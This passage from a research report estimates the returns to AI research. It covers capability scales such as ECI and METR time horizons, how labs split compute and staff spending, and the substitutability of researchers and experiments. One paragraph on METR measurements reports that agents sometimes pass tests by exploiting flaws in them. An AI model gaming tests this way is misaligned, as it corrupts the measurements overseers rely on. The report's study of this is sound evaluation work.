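| Effective compute, exp(ECI/6.5) | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| Time horizon, doubling every 5 points | 8-fold | 1.9 |

None of these ratios is the return to research alone, because companies also bought more training computation during the year and the output includes the resulting gains. But the ratios show that a claim such as "returns to AI research are above 1" means little without a unit. The same problem arose with chips, where measuring transistor width instead of density halves r.

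The choice of unit does not affect whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. That depends on the effect of better algorithms on capability multiplied by the effect of capability on research effort. If the unit is exp(ECI), 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 6.5 per cent. If the unit is effective compute, it raises capability by only 1 per cent, but each per cent then adds 6.5 times as much to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the product is the same. An error arises only when the two effects come from studies that use different units.

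### Arguments for a particular scale

Effective compute is the easiest scale to defend, because it ties the ECI to something a company can buy. Cunningham and colleagues report that the ECI has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, over many orders of magnitude. At 6.5 points per log unit, one point corresponds to about 17 per cent more effective compute.

But it values capability by what it costs to reach and not by what it can do. A tenfold increase in computation counts as the same gain whether it takes a model from nonsense to grammatical sentences or from good research assistance to excellent research. The conversion also assumes that better algorithms and more computation are interchangeable, and the largest algorithmic gains of the past decade were worth more in bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

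$$C = \min(A,T)\cdot T$$

where C is capability and T is training computation. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing.

Economic value would be a more meaningful unit. METR observed in a 2026 note on ways to measure AI agents that the right scale depends on what the user wants. For someone who can't check an agent's work, going from 95 to 100 per cent reliability may be worth far more than going from 40 to 45. A scale that counts the nines in the success rate can express this, with 90 per cent as one nine, 99 per cent as two and 99.9 per cent as three. On this scale, going from 90 to 99 per cent is about 26 times as large a step as going from 40 to 45. A user who reviews every answer might value the two steps very differently from one who can't.

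Value also depends on what else is available. An agent that does a $500 job for $20 saves $480, but only $5 once a competitor offers the same job for $25. Recorded economic effects have also been small so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. A scale based on those answers would show hardly any progress, although benchmark scores rose a lot over the same period. Slow adoption probably explains much of the difference, which is a reason not to treat revenue or output as a direct measure of what models can do.

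In automated research, the value of a better model is how much research it adds. This can be measured as how many more copies of the old model would do as much work as the new one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one ECI point is equivalent to 16 to 35 per cent more copies, based on a 2023 Epoch AI study of the trade-off between training a better model and running a weaker one for longer.

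That range is rough because it comes from dividing the results of two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. An exchange rate also can't be defined when the old model can't do the task at all. If no number of copies of a 2023 model could find a certain bug, the gain from a model that finds it can't be expressed as a number of copies. METR's note cites evidence that newer models mainly make more tasks achievable, rather than doing the same tasks for less money.

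### A year's gain, divided between computation and algorithms

With a conversion from effective compute to ECI points, one can estimate how much of a year's progress came from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues supply the ingredients but do not do this sum. They put the slope at about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of computation, the growth of training computation at 4 to 5 times a year and the growth of algorithmic efficiency at 3 times a year. Taking 4.5 for computation gives

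$$6.5 \times \ln 4.5 \approx 9.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 6.5 \times \ln 3 \approx 7.1$$

or 16.9 points a year in total. The observed rate is a little lower. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives about 15 points a year since April 2024.

A discrepancy of two or three points is small, given the inputs, but the agreement may be partly accidental. The slope of 6.5 comes from a regression of ECI on log computation across different models. Later models tend to have both more computation and better algorithms, so unless the regression controls for release date, the slope includes some of the effect of better algorithms. Adding a separate contribution for algorithms then counts that part twice.

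*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids this by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, where the algorithms and data are the same. The average slope across three generations of Meta's Llama models was 0.168 in the original units. That converts to about 4 ECI points using the two anchor models, or nearly 5 if one anchor is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June version. If the true slope is 4 and computation and algorithms improve at the rates above, a regression that ignores dates would give a slope of about 6.9, which is close enough to 6.5 to suggest that double counting is a real problem.

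The table shows what the choice of slope implies. The first and third rows give the total calculated from the two assumed growth rates. The second row gives the slope needed to produce 14.5 points a year, and the last gives the algorithmic growth needed to do so.

| ECI points per log unit | From 4.5× computation | From algorithms | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 9.8 | 7.1 (3× a year) | 16.9 |
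| 5.6 | 8.4 | 6.1 (3× a year) | 14.5 |
| 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 (3× a year) | 10.4 |
| 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 (8.3× a year) | 14.5 |

With the within-family slope, algorithms have to improve about eightfold a year to explain the observed trend. That rate is near the upper end of the central estimates from records of AI models. The algorithms' share of the yearly gain rises from about two-fifths to almost three-fifths. If research effort triples each year, r for algorithmic efficiency is 1 in the second row and 1.9 in the fourth, although both rows fit the same 14.5 points.

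The Llama estimate is uncertain too. It rests on 12 models, and the slopes of the three families range from 0.12 to 0.20. Repeating the calculation in the last row with a slope of 0.12 gives algorithmic growth of about 35-fold a year, while a slope of 0.20 gives about 5-fold. Companies have also published little about training computation since 2024, so the factor of 4.5 is extrapolated for the years in question.

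Some of the gain may come from neither training compute nor better algorithms. A reasoning model scores higher when it can use more computing power on each problem, even if its training is unchanged. The calculation leaves out this extra computing power, so it attributes the resulting points to better algorithms. Some of those points do come from better algorithms, since researchers had to work out how to train models to use the extra time, but the rest come from the computing power that the tester paid for.

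### Narrow and broad capability

A single score describes models well only if they improve at everything together. This is roughly true of the benchmarks in the index. On those with more than 40 scores, the original fit explained 81 per cent of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that involves working with images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. A separate analysis of the same data found a second dimension of ability, called "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

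The index can also miss abilities that no benchmark tests. Its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where computers can mark the answers and developers can train models on similar problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests that recent gains have been uneven. It looked for a speed-up in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index made from WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers have not concentrated on that kind of work. But there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison, so the test could have missed a speed-up.

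Cunningham and colleagues divide capability into a narrow kind, which helps improve AI algorithms, and a broad kind, which matters to the rest of the economy. Because only the narrow kind feeds back into AI research, algorithms could improve faster and faster while most other abilities improve slowly.

The model adds up the effects of existing efficiency on further progress, including the effect of better AI researchers. If the total is above 1, efficiency growth speeds up by itself. For growth in broad capability to speed up as well, the total must stay above 1 after adding the rate at which the benefit of further efficiency is changing. Suppose the total is 1.2, but each 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes the next one 0.3 per cent less effective at improving broad capability. The adjusted total is then 0.9, so efficiency growth speeds up while growth in broad capability slows down. This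 could happen if optimising code needs only more computation, while good judgement in medicine or management needs data that nobody has collected.

Narrow ability might not even be enough for AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 per cent, and making it free cuts the total by half. Overall efficiency could at most double, so progress would be fast at first and then stall until someone improved the other process.

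When METR studied other kinds of task, it found similar exponential growth in several fields but very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Agents also performed substantially worse when METR judged their whole work instead of running automatic tests. The similar growth rates are reassuring for estimating returns, because r depends on the growth of the horizon and not on its level. But METR could compare only fields that already had benchmarks.

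### Where the scales run out

A benchmark measures best when models get about half of it right. Scores near zero or 100 per cent carry little information, because large differences in ability hardly change them. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent. As models improve, the best ones score in this range on fewer benchmarks, and those that remain are the newest and hardest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that estimates of these benchmarks' difficulty are probably too high, because few models have yet scored well on them. The scale is therefore least certain at the top, where people most want to see whether progress is changing.

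The published ranges reflect some of this uncertainty. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9 with a 90 per cent range from 146.6 to 152.6. At 14 points a year, that range covers about five months of progress. Scores can also change when Epoch AI adds new results, even for models that nobody has retested. The ranges do not account for the possibility that developers have tuned a model to the benchmarks.

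METR has too few long tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Creating longer tasks is expensive because timing a 40-hour task requires several professionals to spend a week each on it.

Cheating adds further uncertainty. An agent sometimes passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it, and METR's staff have to find these attempts and decide how to count them. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about four and a half doublings. At 5 ECI points per doubling, that would be about 23 points, or more than a year and a half of progress. Any estimate of returns that ends with this model is at least that uncertain.

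The measured horizon also depends on the agent's budget. METR's 2026 note quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in its own tests that success rates were too high to calculate a horizon when there was no cap on how much text an agent could generate. If agents come to beat people at every level of spending, human time will stop being a useful yardstick. Researchers could still compare the cost of reaching the same result with an agent and with a person, and that ratio would have no upper limit.

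### Disputes about the time horizon

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from the end of 2025, makes the most specific criticism. In 2025, the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, and METR's collection had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60 per cent of the tasks that took one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. By the essay's count, there were only six tasks in that range, most of them cybersecurity contests. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can noticeably raise a horizon. A company could also raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, since descriptions of the tasks are public and the laboratories already prioritise cybersecurity and machine learning.

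METR's researchers largely accept the criticism about the number of tasks. One researcher who co-wrote the original paper put the limited number and range of tasks near the top of his list of reasons why people overrate the measure. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa and colleagues argue that the trend is more reliable than any single value, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. This argument is weaker for recent models, because their estimated horizons depend on a few long tasks that earlier models all failed.

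The essay also suggests that the logistic curve may produce the exponential trend by itself. To check the choice of curve, a METR employee fitted a different one, which gave much wider error bars but the same trend. Another commenter also found the same trend after estimating each horizon only from tasks of similar length. The METR employee said the growth is exponential because the tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length and models' raw scores on them rise at a steady rate.

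This explanation raises the harder question of which scale to use, which a third commenter illustrated with raw scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 66 per cent on METR's tasks, GPT-5 scored 70 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is about three times o3's, so a year of heavy investment would appear as a tripling of ability on a chart of horizons but as a gain of nine percentage points on a chart of raw scores.

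Raw scores depend on the mix of tasks, so they are not a neutral alternative to horizons. Adding a hundred trivial tasks would shrink the gap between the scores of o3 and Opus 4.5, but it should barely affect their horizons. The case for horizons therefore depends on whether human time is a good measure of difficulty. It isn't for a pocket calculator, which multiplies any two numbers that fit on its display, however long that would take a person. For language models, human time is related to difficulty, but only loosely. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and that they do worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones that take people equally long.

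The horizon also depends on whose times set the standard. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's software, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. Using staff times instead would shorten every horizon by a similar factor, but the growth rate would stay the same only if that factor were the same for short and long tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming tasks, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the people who estimated times for SWE-bench may have been too optimistic about the easier tasks. Such an error would make the horizon appear to grow faster, and here it would double any estimate of r that uses the horizon as its output.

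A METR researcher who defended the logarithmic scale argued that long tasks consist of several shorter ones, as a shopping trip consists of a drive, the shopping and a drive home, so each step up in complexity multiplies the time. But he guessed that doubling the horizon might speed up work on long projects by a factor of only about 1.2. A user would have to step in half as often, but each problem would take longer to sort out, because the agent would have written more code that the user didn't understand. With three doublings a year, as in the example above, the speedup compounds to a factor of 1.7 a year. If effort triples, the ratio of output growth to effort growth is then 0.5, compared with 1.9 when the horizon itself is the measure of output.

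## Company records: how much research effort goes in

Estimating the returns to research effort in AI also requires knowing how fast that effort has grown. Most of it happens inside a few companies that publish little about it. The available figures come from investor documents, share listings and press reports. They cover different companies and years, and are based on different definitions. Most are consistent with effort roughly tripling each year.

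### What to count

AI research has three main inputs. Researchers decide what to try, write code and interpret results. Experimental compute runs the trials, from small test models to practice runs for full-scale training. Inference compute runs finished models. It counts as research effort when those models write code or analyse results for the laboratory instead of serving customers.

The same chips can do all of this work, as well as final training runs, so a company's total computing bill is a poor measure of its research effort. Laboratories also buy data, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate input to capability. They found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on it.

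### Why spending shares can serve as weights

Combining the inputs requires the elasticity of effort with respect to each one. Nobody can observe these elasticities directly, but a company that minimises its costs reveals them through its spending.

Suppose a laboratory buys a quantity $X_i$ of each input at a price $p_i$. It will move money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount, m, to research effort:

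$$\frac{\partial I/\partial X_i}{p_i} = m \quad\text{so}\quad X_i\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial X_i} = m\,p_i X_i$$

The right side of the second equation is m times the spending on that input. Dividing by the sum over all inputs cancels m and leaves the input's share of spending, $S_i$:

$$S_i = \frac{X_i\,\partial I/\partial X_i}{\sum_j X_j\,\partial I/\partial X_j}$$

The last step assumes constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles effort. In that case the denominator equals I, by a result known as Euler's theorem, and

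$$S_i = \frac{\partial I}{\partial X_i}\cdot\frac{X_i}{I}$$

which is the definition of the elasticity. Constant returns are a harmless assumption here because effort has no natural unit. If doubling everything less than doubles the speed of progress, λ in the Jones equation accounts for the loss. The growth of effort is then the spend-weighted average of the growth of its inputs:

$$g_I = \sum_i S_i\,g_i$$

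Here is an example with invented figures for one year.

| Input | Spending before | Quantity | Price | Spending after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | $40 million | 2× | +10% | $88 million |
| Experimental compute | $50 million | 3× | −30% | $105 million |
| Inference for research | $10 million | 10× | −30% | $70 million |

Effort grows 2.9-fold using the spending shares from the start of the year and 3.6-fold using those from the end. The second figure is higher because inference rose from 10 to 27 per cent of spending. The formula is exact only for small changes, so a reasonable compromise is to average the two sets of shares, which gives 3.2-fold growth. Adjusting spending for input prices gives the same answer. The budget grew 2.63-fold while input prices fell by about 17 per cent on average, and 2.63 divided by 0.83 is about 3.2.

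### When companies do not minimise costs

The derivation fails if a company can't buy as much of an input as it wants at the going price. Anthropic has described itself as short of computing power, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Its spending in any quarter therefore partly reflects what its managers expected more than a year earlier.

Wrong weights cause the largest errors when inputs grow at very different rates. Suppose a laboratory spends equal amounts on staff and compute, but the last dollar of compute is worth three times as much as the last dollar of staff. The true elasticity of compute is then 0.75, not the 0.5 implied by spending shares. If staff double and compute triples, effort grows 2.7-fold, and the estimate based on spending shares is 2.4-fold, a tolerable error. If staff double and compute grows tenfold, effort grows 6.7-fold, but the estimate is only 4.5-fold.

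Pay can cause a similar error. If a laboratory has to raise everyone else's salary to hire one more researcher, that researcher costs more than their own salary. The laboratory will therefore stop hiring while another researcher would still be worth more than their salary, so the share of spending on staff understates their elasticity.

### Staff and chips

Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of headcount growth, one for the leading laboratories from 2023 to 2025 and one for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. In both, total staff grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year.

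For computing power, they cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. More recent figures from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* suggest a slowdown, with the computing power of the chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Since the stock consists of past sales, its growth should gradually fall towards the same rate if sales continue on this path.

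An individual laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world's supply if the laboratory takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures are in dollars, so if the price of computation fell, the amount grew faster than the spending.

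### How much of the computing is research

Compute budgets include final training runs, but these are a small part of the total. Josh You estimated for Epoch AI in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that about 10 per cent of this went to the final training of released models.

The $5 billion combines $3 billion that OpenAI classified as training with about $2 billion of research compute. OpenAI's documents put the research cost at $1 billion a year, spread over several years, and You assumed two years. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the end of that year are projections. Most of the estimated cost of final training comes from one model, GPT-4.5. You estimated that it used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million, but the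 total could be anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion, so the 10 per cent figure is rough.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies that had just gone public. Final training runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Much of MiniMax's figure depends on a guess about one video model. Without that model's training, the share is about 12 per cent.

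The spending left after subtracting the final runs covers experiments, but also generating training text and training models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu also point out that the shares measure money, not computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after a failed job, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less actual computation than a dollar spent on final training.

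### The shares that are available

A few accounts let readers compare spending on staff and compute. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI, which took the Chinese companies' figures from their listing documents and Anthropic's from press reports.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
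| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at least 59% |

Compute's share falls to about 70 per cent at both Chinese companies when final training runs are removed using the percentages above. The true share is probably higher, because the staff costs include people who do no research.

In the central case, compute grows 3.3-fold a year and staff grow 2.5-fold, so effort grows 3.0-fold with weights of 70 per cent for compute and 30 per cent for staff. At the low end of the evidence, compute grows 2.5-fold and staff double, so effort grows 2.3-fold with the same weights. Reversing the weights in the central case only lowers the result from 3.0 to 2.7, because the two inputs have been growing at similar rates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both inputs triple, so effort also triples whatever the weights.

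Anthropic's effort has probably grown faster. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on 26 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. That is almost a fivefold increase, while total compute spending grew 3.8-fold. These estimates include final training runs and any use of Claude by employees, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides the cost of its shared chips between research and customers.

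### A hundredfold rise in coding inference

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this to imply that research effort is now growing much faster than before. But OpenAI gave only the ratio, so although the share can't have started above 1 per cent, it could have ended at 2 per cent or at 60.

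The weighted average alone would not support that inference, even with the actual shares. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 research chips and moves 99 of them from experiments to coding. Coding inference grows 100-fold, from 1 chip to 100, while experimental compute shrinks by about 10 per cent. A chip-hour costs the same in both uses, so if the laboratory allocates its chips well at each step, the last hour spent on each adds the same value. The loss in experiments then cancels the gain in coding, and the combined input grows only as fast as the total number of chips.

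Effort could still have risen for a different reason. A newer model may get more done in each chip-hour, which a count of chips misses. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this elsewhere in their model by multiplying inference compute by a measure of the AI's capability, so a better AI counts as more researchers. Or OpenAI may have been slow to use its own models for coding, even though that was already the better use of the chips. Either would explain why the company made such a large shift, but a 100-fold change in a share doesn't measure the size of either effect.

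### What companies have not published

The most important missing data are spending shares over time. Each of the accounts above covers one period, and no laboratory has published the share of its research budget that goes to inference. If that share is growing quickly, as OpenAI's statement suggests, weights from 2025 may already be out of date.

Researchers also lack a price index for research inputs. Anthropic's fivefold increase in spending bought five times as much computation if prices stayed the same, and seven times as much if they fell by 30 per cent. An index would have to adjust chip prices for performance and allow for long-term contracts. It would also have to track the salaries of comparable researchers from year to year. Epoch AI counts pay in company shares as part of staff costs, and the recorded cost of that pay can rise with the company's valuation even if the company hires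 nobody.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their total research spending each year, along with an index that the companies construct themselves. This would reveal less about a company's plans than a full budget breakdown. They also ask for staff numbers by seniority and role, so that researchers and engineers can count as separate inputs.

### Staff who are not researchers

Without such figures, people who study research effort most often use total headcount instead, which includes sales, legal and support staff. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used headcounts from the data company PitchBook that do not separate researchers from other staff. They note that this is not a problem if researchers remain a constant fraction of the staff.

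Total headcount tracks the number of researchers only if their share of staff stays constant, which is unlikely for a company that has just started selling a popular product. If a laboratory grows from 1,000 people to 3,000 while the proportion of researchers falls from 60 to 30 per cent, the number of researchers rises only from 600 to 900. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's sales and marketing costs rose 16-fold in the year to the first half of 2026, while its research and development costs rose about fivefold. Much of the sales and marketing spending consists of fees to partners, so it doesn't directly measure staff, but it shows how quickly the commercial side of a laboratory can outgrow the rest.

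### Papers and authors

Counts of papers and authors go back further than company accounts, and they cover universities. But economists disagree about whether papers measure research effort or its output. Bloom and colleagues used publications to measure effort in medical research, whereas *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) treats papers as an output of AI research. Using papers for both would make research productivity look constant, because the two series would be identical.

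Publication also depends on company policy, so a laboratory that stopped publishing would appear to have stopped doing research, even if its researchers were working harder than ever. Author counts also give a month of help the same weight as a year of full-time work.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Douglas and Verstyuk define the inputs much more broadly. They count everyone in the United States who works in a computer-related occupation, and they estimate the country's stock of computing power from official investment figures. They set the elasticity of computing at 0.20, based on payroll's share of the output of research organisations. Cunningham and colleagues use the same cost-share argument, but the AI companies' accounts imply an elasticity of about 0.7.

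The computing power in Douglas and Verstyuk's data roughly doubles every two years. With an elasticity of 0.20, this adds about 7 per cent a year to research effort, whereas effort at the leading laboratories roughly triples each year. Much of the gap arises because Douglas and Verstyuk assume that a constant fraction of US computing power goes to AI, although they cite evidence against this. Revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from the equivalent of 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022.

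Counting only one company's researchers overstates the growth in research effort, as the Intel series did for chips. When a researcher leaves a university for OpenAI, OpenAI's count rises but the world total stays the same.

### Work done elsewhere

A laboratory also benefits from research that it doesn't pay for, because its staff read papers, hire people from competitors and study rival models. Suppose a laboratory grows from 100 researchers to 300 in a year, while the number of outside researchers grows from 2,000 to 2,200. If each outside researcher contributes half as much to the laboratory's progress as one of its own, its effective research force grows from 1,100 to 1,400, a factor of about 1.3. Anyone who counts only the laboratory's own staff will conclude that effort tripled, and will therefore underestimate the returns.

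If learning from others were a good substitute for experiments, laboratories behind the frontier should spend less of their compute on experiments and more on final training. Denain and Wu checked this with their three companies. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not fit, because the share it spends on final training is almost as small as OpenAI's. The question remains open because there are only three companies and the estimates have wide error margins.

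Epoch AI argues that imitation would not close a tenfold gap in computing power. Even a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would still have to train a new model, which might take three months, and often it would have to work out the method first. Both Chinese companies still use several times as much compute for other research and development as for final training, so imitation has not replaced their own experiments.

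Adding up research effort across the whole industry avoids the problem of outside help, but it counts duplicated work in full. If five laboratories secretly run the same failed experiment, the total includes all five, although the field learns no more than it would from one.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

The weights in the formula can also change as the mix of inputs changes. Adding researchers without adding experimental compute soon achieves little if the two are complements, but if they are good substitutes, researchers can make up for running fewer experiments, for instance by choosing them better. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well one substitutes for the other. They used the same kind of production function as Growiec and colleagues, with experimental compute, E, in place of laboratory equipment and L for the number of researchers. The table shows what different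 values of the elasticity of substitution, σ, imply if both inputs start at 1 with equal weights and E stays fixed. The values of σ are close to estimates in the paper.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | no limit |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 273 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The question matters most for AI systems that could replace researchers. Whitfill and Wu show that with a fixed stock of chips and σ above 1, progress would accelerate without limit if r is above 1, as in the simple loop. With σ below 1, this would happen only if β were negative. They consider that implausible because a fixed team of people would then also get faster and faster. But with σ just below 1, as in the middle row of the table, effort can grow a few hundredfold before it reaches the ceiling, so the threshold at σ = 1 may matter little in practice.

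### Wages and the price of compute

A company that minimises its costs will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to pay. The size of its response reveals σ:

$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{p}$$

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of computation. If the relative price of compute halves, a laboratory with a σ of 1 doubles its compute per researcher, and one with a σ of 2.58 raises it sixfold.

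Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Some wages came from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI, and the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. The regression gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

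As models grow, useful experiments may have to grow too, because a trick that works in a tiny model can fail in a huge one. A second version of the model therefore replaces experimental compute with E/T, the number of frontier-size experiments that compute could run, where T is the compute used for training. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra frontier-size experiments.

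An invented laboratory shows how the same history can support both answers.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's yearly pay | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Price of a unit of compute | $1,000 | $100 |
| Units in a frontier training run | 100 | 10,000 |
| Researchers | 10 | 20 |
| Units of experimental compute | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Units per researcher | 100 | 10,000 |
| Frontier-size experiments per researcher | 1 | 1 |

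The price of a unit of compute fell by 90%, and the laboratory used 100 times as many units per researcher, so σ is 2. But σ is 0 when calculated from frontier-size experiments, because the laboratory still ran one per researcher after their price rose from $100,000 to $1 million.

### Why the result is unresolved

Neither estimate uses real data on experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 at a third of its training compute spending, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Later estimates from Epoch AI suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs. The regression absorbs a constant error in the ratio, but both estimates would be biased if the true ratio changed over the decade, and there is no record of whether it did.

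The assumption is especially damaging to the second version. If experimental compute is always a third of training compute, every laboratory can run the same number of frontier-size experiments every year. Once the regression controls for training compute, headcount is the only thing left for it to explain. The estimate of −0.10 therefore describes only how staff numbers varied with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong because the assumption holds the number of experiments constant.

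The first version has its own weaknesses. Using only data from 2020 onwards reduces σ to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating compute prices differently gives 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, which changes the conclusion from substitutes to mild complements, although 1 is still plausible. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe their checks as qualitatively similar to the main result. They also point out that adding training compute to the regression, which changed the estimate of σ completely, should not have changed it if the first version were right.

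Wages and compute use may also rise together for another reason, such as a new method that makes researchers more valuable and also needs more chips. To address this, Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers as an instrument for the ratio of wages to compute prices, and got estimates of 2.77 and 0.13 for the two versions. The instrument does not help choose between the versions or make up for the missing data on experiments. Whitfill and Wu conclude that it is not obvious which version is correct. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and say nobody knows whether larger training runs require larger experiments.

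The best evidence would come from a laboratory that gave its teams random amounts of staff and compute, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest running the experiment with AI systems in place of some of the staff, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answer for both would indicate λ, and the other two would help to identify σ. But managers would have to be very precise, because with equal weights on researchers and compute, doubling the researchers alone raises effort by 40 per cent if σ is 0.89 and by 47 per cent if it is 2.58.

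## Estimates that divide AI progress by research effort

The table gives estimates of r for AI, found by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It uses four rates of efficiency growth, all within the range of estimates from records of AI models, and three rates of effort growth in line with company accounts. The rates are continuous, so tripling counts as ln 3, or about 1.1. These ratios are simple arithmetic, not published estimates.

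| Growth of A per year | r if effort grows 2.3-fold | r if effort triples | r if effort grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 2.5× | 1.1 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 3× | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| 10× | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

If effort triples every year, r could be anywhere from 0.37 to 2.1, depending on the rate of efficiency growth. The lowest rate is close to what Gundlach and colleagues found for small training runs of a fixed size, and the highest is Anson Ho's best guess for Epoch AI in 2026. Raising the rate from 2.5 to 3 times a year moves r from 0.83 to 1, and the records of AI models are far too imprecise to distinguish those two rates.

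Both growth rates also have to cover the same work. A laboratory's researchers work on post-training as well as pre-training, but most efficiency estimates near 3 cover only pre-training. Dividing such an estimate by growth in the laboratory's total research effort ignores part of what the researchers achieved, so r comes out too low. Ho's rougher figure of 10 covers all training, so it is a better match for total research effort.

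For Stockfish, dividing the growth rates gave an r about three times too high, because the project was still far from balanced growth. In AI, the error should shrink faster if effort has grown steadily. If effort triples every year and λ is 0.5, the error halves about every 15 months, compared with almost every eight years for Stockfish.

### The published values

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four kinds of software besides chess: computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. A SAT solver checks whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best plan within given limits, for example the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries. Ho and Whitfill later re-estimated r for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models.

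Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025) adjust the earlier estimates for factors missing from the data. They measure software by how many copies of an AI system would do the same amount of research.

| Field | Output | Effort | Method | r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
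| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Training computation | Authors | Bayesian | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
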